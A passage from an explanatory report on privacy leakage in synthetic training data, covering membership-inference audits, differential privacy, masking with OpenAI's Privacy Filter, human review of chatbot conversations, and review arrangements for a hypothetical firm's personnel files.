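| Real news articles | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Invented film reviews | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Invented news articles | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Even with an AUC of only 0.74, an attack can be right about most of the records it flags, because the attacker doesn't have to judge every record. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the unused film reviews, the attack found 10.4 percent of the used ones. With 500 of each, it would flag 52 used reviews and 5 unused ones, so about 91 percent of the flagged reviews would be used ones.

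A search for copied sentences would not have revealed this leak. In a related test on film reviews, eight-word sequences from a test record almost never appeared in the synthetic text. On average, 29.6 of a record's word pairs appeared in the synthetic text if the generator had trained on that record, compared with 28.0 if it had not.

The choice of test records also affects how much privacy loss a test detects. The generator memorised strings of near-random words very well but seldom reproduced anything like them, so a test with random codes would understate the loss. Records with a natural beginning and an odd ending were easier to detect in the generator's output.

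The attacker in this study knew the rest of the private dataset and how the generator was trained, and 12 copies of a record is a lot. But repetition is common when developers make data from documents. A pipeline that generates ten questions about one dispute file may put the same fact into the training data ten times.

### A stronger attack

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on internal emails from the American energy company Enron, made public during a federal investigation, and on 3,000 planted emails. They then had the model write 100,000 synthetic emails.

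Instead of counting word pairs, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma on the synthetic emails. Each test email c received the score

s(c) = log P(c | model after this training) − log P(c | model before it)

A single record may slightly shift thousands of synthetic texts, much as a teacher model's preference for cats can affect the lists of numbers it generates. Training a second model on all the texts adds these shifts together. The table shows how many of the planted emails each attack found when it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other emails.

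| Planted emails | Copies of each | Found by counting word pairs | Found by training a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real emails | 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Invented emails in ordinary language | 10 | 1.2% | 17.2% |
| Invented emails, partly garbled | 10 | 1.5% | 32.7% |
| Invented emails in ordinary language | 3 | 1.1% | 2.8% |

Mitchell and colleagues ran the word-pair attack without comparison models, which makes it weaker than the version in *The Canary's Echo*. Even so, a dataset that passed the older test could fail a newer one. In the last row, reducing the copies from ten to three removed most of the leak, so deleting duplicates protects privacy as well as variety.

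The second model could also complete some of the planted emails from their opening words, although it was never trained on those emails. An attacker who knows how a dispute file begins might recover part of the rest.

### Accidental matches

A generator that has learned the usual format of phone numbers will sometimes produce a real person's number by chance, so a real number in synthetic data is not necessarily a leak. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such chance matches occur by randomly splitting private records in half and giving the generator only one half.

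In a financial dataset, there were 763 matches between personal details in the synthetic text and details in the real records. Of these, 271 belonged to people in the half of the records that the generator never received, so those matches were accidental. The other 492 belonged to people in the training half, but about 271 of them were probably accidental too, which leaves roughly 220 that training seems to have caused.

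The method doesn't require planted records or access to the generator, so Alder Freight could use it by holding back half of its dispute files. It gives a fairer count of leaks, but an employee's real phone number in the data is still a problem for that employee, however it got there.

### What differential privacy promises

These tests can reveal a leak but can't rule one out, because somebody may invent a better attack. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It limits how much any single record can change the output:

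e^(−ε) ≤ P[M(D + x) ∈ Y] / P[M(D) ∈ Y] ≤ e^ε

M is the process that turns private data into synthetic data, D is a dataset, x is one additional record, and Y is any set of possible outputs. The limit must hold for every choice of D, x and Y. In plain words, ε (epsilon) sets how much one person's file can change the odds of anything that comes out. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an employee's file was in the data:

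| ε | Largest factor by which the file can change the odds | Most certain the observer can become |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

Calling data "differentially private" means little without the value of ε, which limits the privacy loss. At ε = 10, the guarantee would allow an attacker to become nearly certain whether a record was in the training data, though real attacks may achieve much less. Most practical versions also allow a very small probability, δ, of exceeding the limit. If the guarantee covers a single file and an employee appears in five, the limit for that employee is 5ε.

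The standard way to train a model with this guarantee changes each training step. If gᵢ is the correction to the model's weights that example i calls for, the program applies

Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + random noise

The division scales any correction larger than C down to size C, which limits the effect of any one example. Noise proportional to C then hides the effect that remains.

Differential privacy works well for an organisation that wants synthetic files resembling its real ones, for example to test software. It is poorly suited to teaching a model the contents of particular documents, because a small ε requires the output to be nearly the same with or without any one record. If only one record contains an exception to the parental-leave policy, differential privacy will hide that exception just as it would hide personal information.

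### What it does in practice

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, tested real records that occurred only once in the training data, focusing on unusual records because they are easier to recognise. After ordinary fine-tuning of a small Llama model, the attack's AUC was between 0.79 and 0.83 on three of four datasets, and it found 34 to 61 percent of the records used in training while wrongly flagging at most 5 percent of the others. With differential privacy, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.65.

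These figures are for the best of 32 scores, which Sun and colleagues picked after seeing the results. With about 100 trials per setting, the best of 32 could come close to 0.6 by luck. The leak without differential privacy is real, because an attack using scores chosen in advance still reached 0.76 to 0.79. The evidence that a leak remains with differential privacy is much weaker. But unusual records were still easier to detect than randomly chosen ones, which luck doesn't readily explain.

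About a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40 percent of the remaining leakage. These records differed from one generator to another, and Sun and colleagues found no feature that predicted which records would leak most. Alder Freight therefore couldn't protect its employees just by removing the files that looked most unusual.

Mitchell and colleagues found that adding very little noise can help. In one experiment, they added so little that the formal privacy guarantee was practically meaningless, yet most kinds of planted email became hard to detect. The emails they had invented in fairly ordinary language were still clearly detectable.

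More noise makes the text worse. Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, fine-tuned open models on interviews about the causes of people's deaths, mental-health posts and book summaries. They then trained a classifier on some of the synthetic texts and tested it. The table gives the range across three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

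| Measure | No differential privacy | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of interviews, in tokens | 184–203 | 31–105 |
| Length of mental-health posts | 144–153 | 62–84 |
| Length of book summaries | 410–516 | 164–196 |
| Accuracy at recognising a cause of death | 87–88% | 84–87% |
| Accuracy at recognising a book's genre (227 genres) | 31–40% | 9–10% |

The texts became 43 to 83 percent shorter, and their grammar and variety declined. The paper's figure of 77 percent for the smallest drop comes from misreading a ratio of 1.77. The synthetic interviews were still good enough for the easier classification task, but the book summaries lost most of the detail needed to tell 227 genres apart. Question-answer pairs depend on such detail, and an answer cut to half its length is likely to lose its exceptions first.

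### Why masking names is weaker

Many organisations mask names and other personal details before they share a text. According to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026), OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open model that does this, on 22 April 2026. It is small enough to run locally, so the unmasked text can stay on the organisation's machines. It looks for eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

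OpenAI reports that Privacy Filter found 98 percent of the personal details in a public test set. At that rate, files with 10,000 such details would still contain about 200 after masking. Performance can be much lower on unfamiliar kinds of text. In one specialised field, the model's F1 score was 54 percent before fine-tuning and 96 percent after.

Even if OpenAI's Privacy Filter perfectly masked all eight kinds of information it covers, the remaining text could still identify people. "The night-shift manager who took leave after her twins were born" contains no name, but her colleagues know who she is. Masking removes only the details on a list, while differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn regardless of what the attacker already knows. OpenAI describes Privacy Filter as "not an anonymization tool" and recommends keeping human review for legal, medical and financial text.

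Masking can also remove the information needed to answer a question. OpenAI's example is an email about a product launch, in which the model replaces the launch date with a label. The masked email still shows that a launch is planned, but a question about its date can no longer be answered from the email.

Sometimes the correct answer to a question is itself confidential. For example, a grounded answer to a question about the price Alder Freight agreed with its largest customer has to give that price. Masking the price makes the question-answer pair useless, and training on the unmasked pair teaches the model the price. Even with a better filter, the company has to either leave the contract out or restrict the trained model to people who may read every document behind its training data.

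### Project Lily

Drawing on internal documents and real prompts, Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read users' conversations with ChatGPT, sometimes in full, and rate its replies. Before rating the replies, a contractor summarises what the user seems to want.

The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI told Cox that a version of Privacy Filter processes the conversations first. The company acknowledged that the filter can miss sensitive details. Contractors have instructions to escalate any personal information they find, but by then they have read it. In some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT to keep the content private.

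Contractors sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier requests above the prompt, and the summary can include where the user lives. This probably helps them judge whether a reply suits the user, but it also makes the user easier to identify. A reviewer of Alder Freight's dispute files would face the same problem, since the details that determine whether an answer is right may also reveal whose dispute it was.

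Contractors who paste prompts into an outside chatbot, as some of those dismissed for using AI may have done, spread the text further.

*Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it tells users about human readers. After he published the article, OpenAI pointed to a help page. Anthropic confirmed that it also has people review conversations from users who turn on the relevant setting, and said it removes account identifiers first.

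Removing names from personal data may not make it legal to train on in Europe. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that an organisation must inform people when it collects their data, before any transfer, whether or not the eventual recipient can identify them. Constantin concludes that OpenAI had to inform users when it collected their conversations, though the case did not concern OpenAI. Italy's data-protection authority had earlier fined the company €15 million, including €9 million for processing personal data without an adequate legal basis. An employer that trains on personnel files should therefore establish its legal basis and decide what to tell employees before it hires any reviewers.

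### Who may review

The safest reviewers are employees who already have permission to read the documents, but few projects have enough of them. SYFTER's developers, for example, showed private business news to outside crowdworkers. Each alternative exposes different text and misses different errors.

| Arrangement | Who gains access to private text | Errors likely to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who may already read the documents | Nobody | Answers they approve from memory, and mistakes that colleagues share |
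| Outside reviewers with masked passages | Outsiders, to whatever the masking misses | Wrong names, dates and amounts hidden behind labels |
| Local generation with a local model judge and no reviewers | Nobody | Mistakes that the generator and the judge both make |
| Outside reviewers with the synthetic text alone | Outsiders, to any private facts in the answers | Unsupported answers, wrong dates and missing exceptions |

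Reviewers can still check parts of an answer against a masked passage. If every date in the leave policy is masked, a reviewer can still see that employees on parental leave have a different deadline, and can reject an answer that leaves this out. But the reviewer can't tell whether the answer gives the right date. In OpenAI's example, the sender and recipient of the email get the same label, so nobody could check which of them promised what.

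Numbered labels would solve part of this problem. A program could replace 31 March with "DATE 1" and 30 September with "DATE 2" in both the policy and the answer, so the reviewer can check whether the answer uses the right date. The method fails when the generator writes "the end of March" and the program doesn't recognise it as the same date.

Reviewers who see only the synthetic text can catch unclear questions, clumsy wording and pairs that contradict each other. They can't judge whether the source documents support an answer, so they would accept an unsupported one such as "By 31 March". Withholding the documents doesn't keep them secret either, because a correct answer about a dispute file repeats part of the file.

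Alder Freight could divide the work by document. Outside reviewers could check pairs made from the leave policy and other texts that contain no secrets, with the full text in front of them. The personnel staff would then have time for the dispute files.
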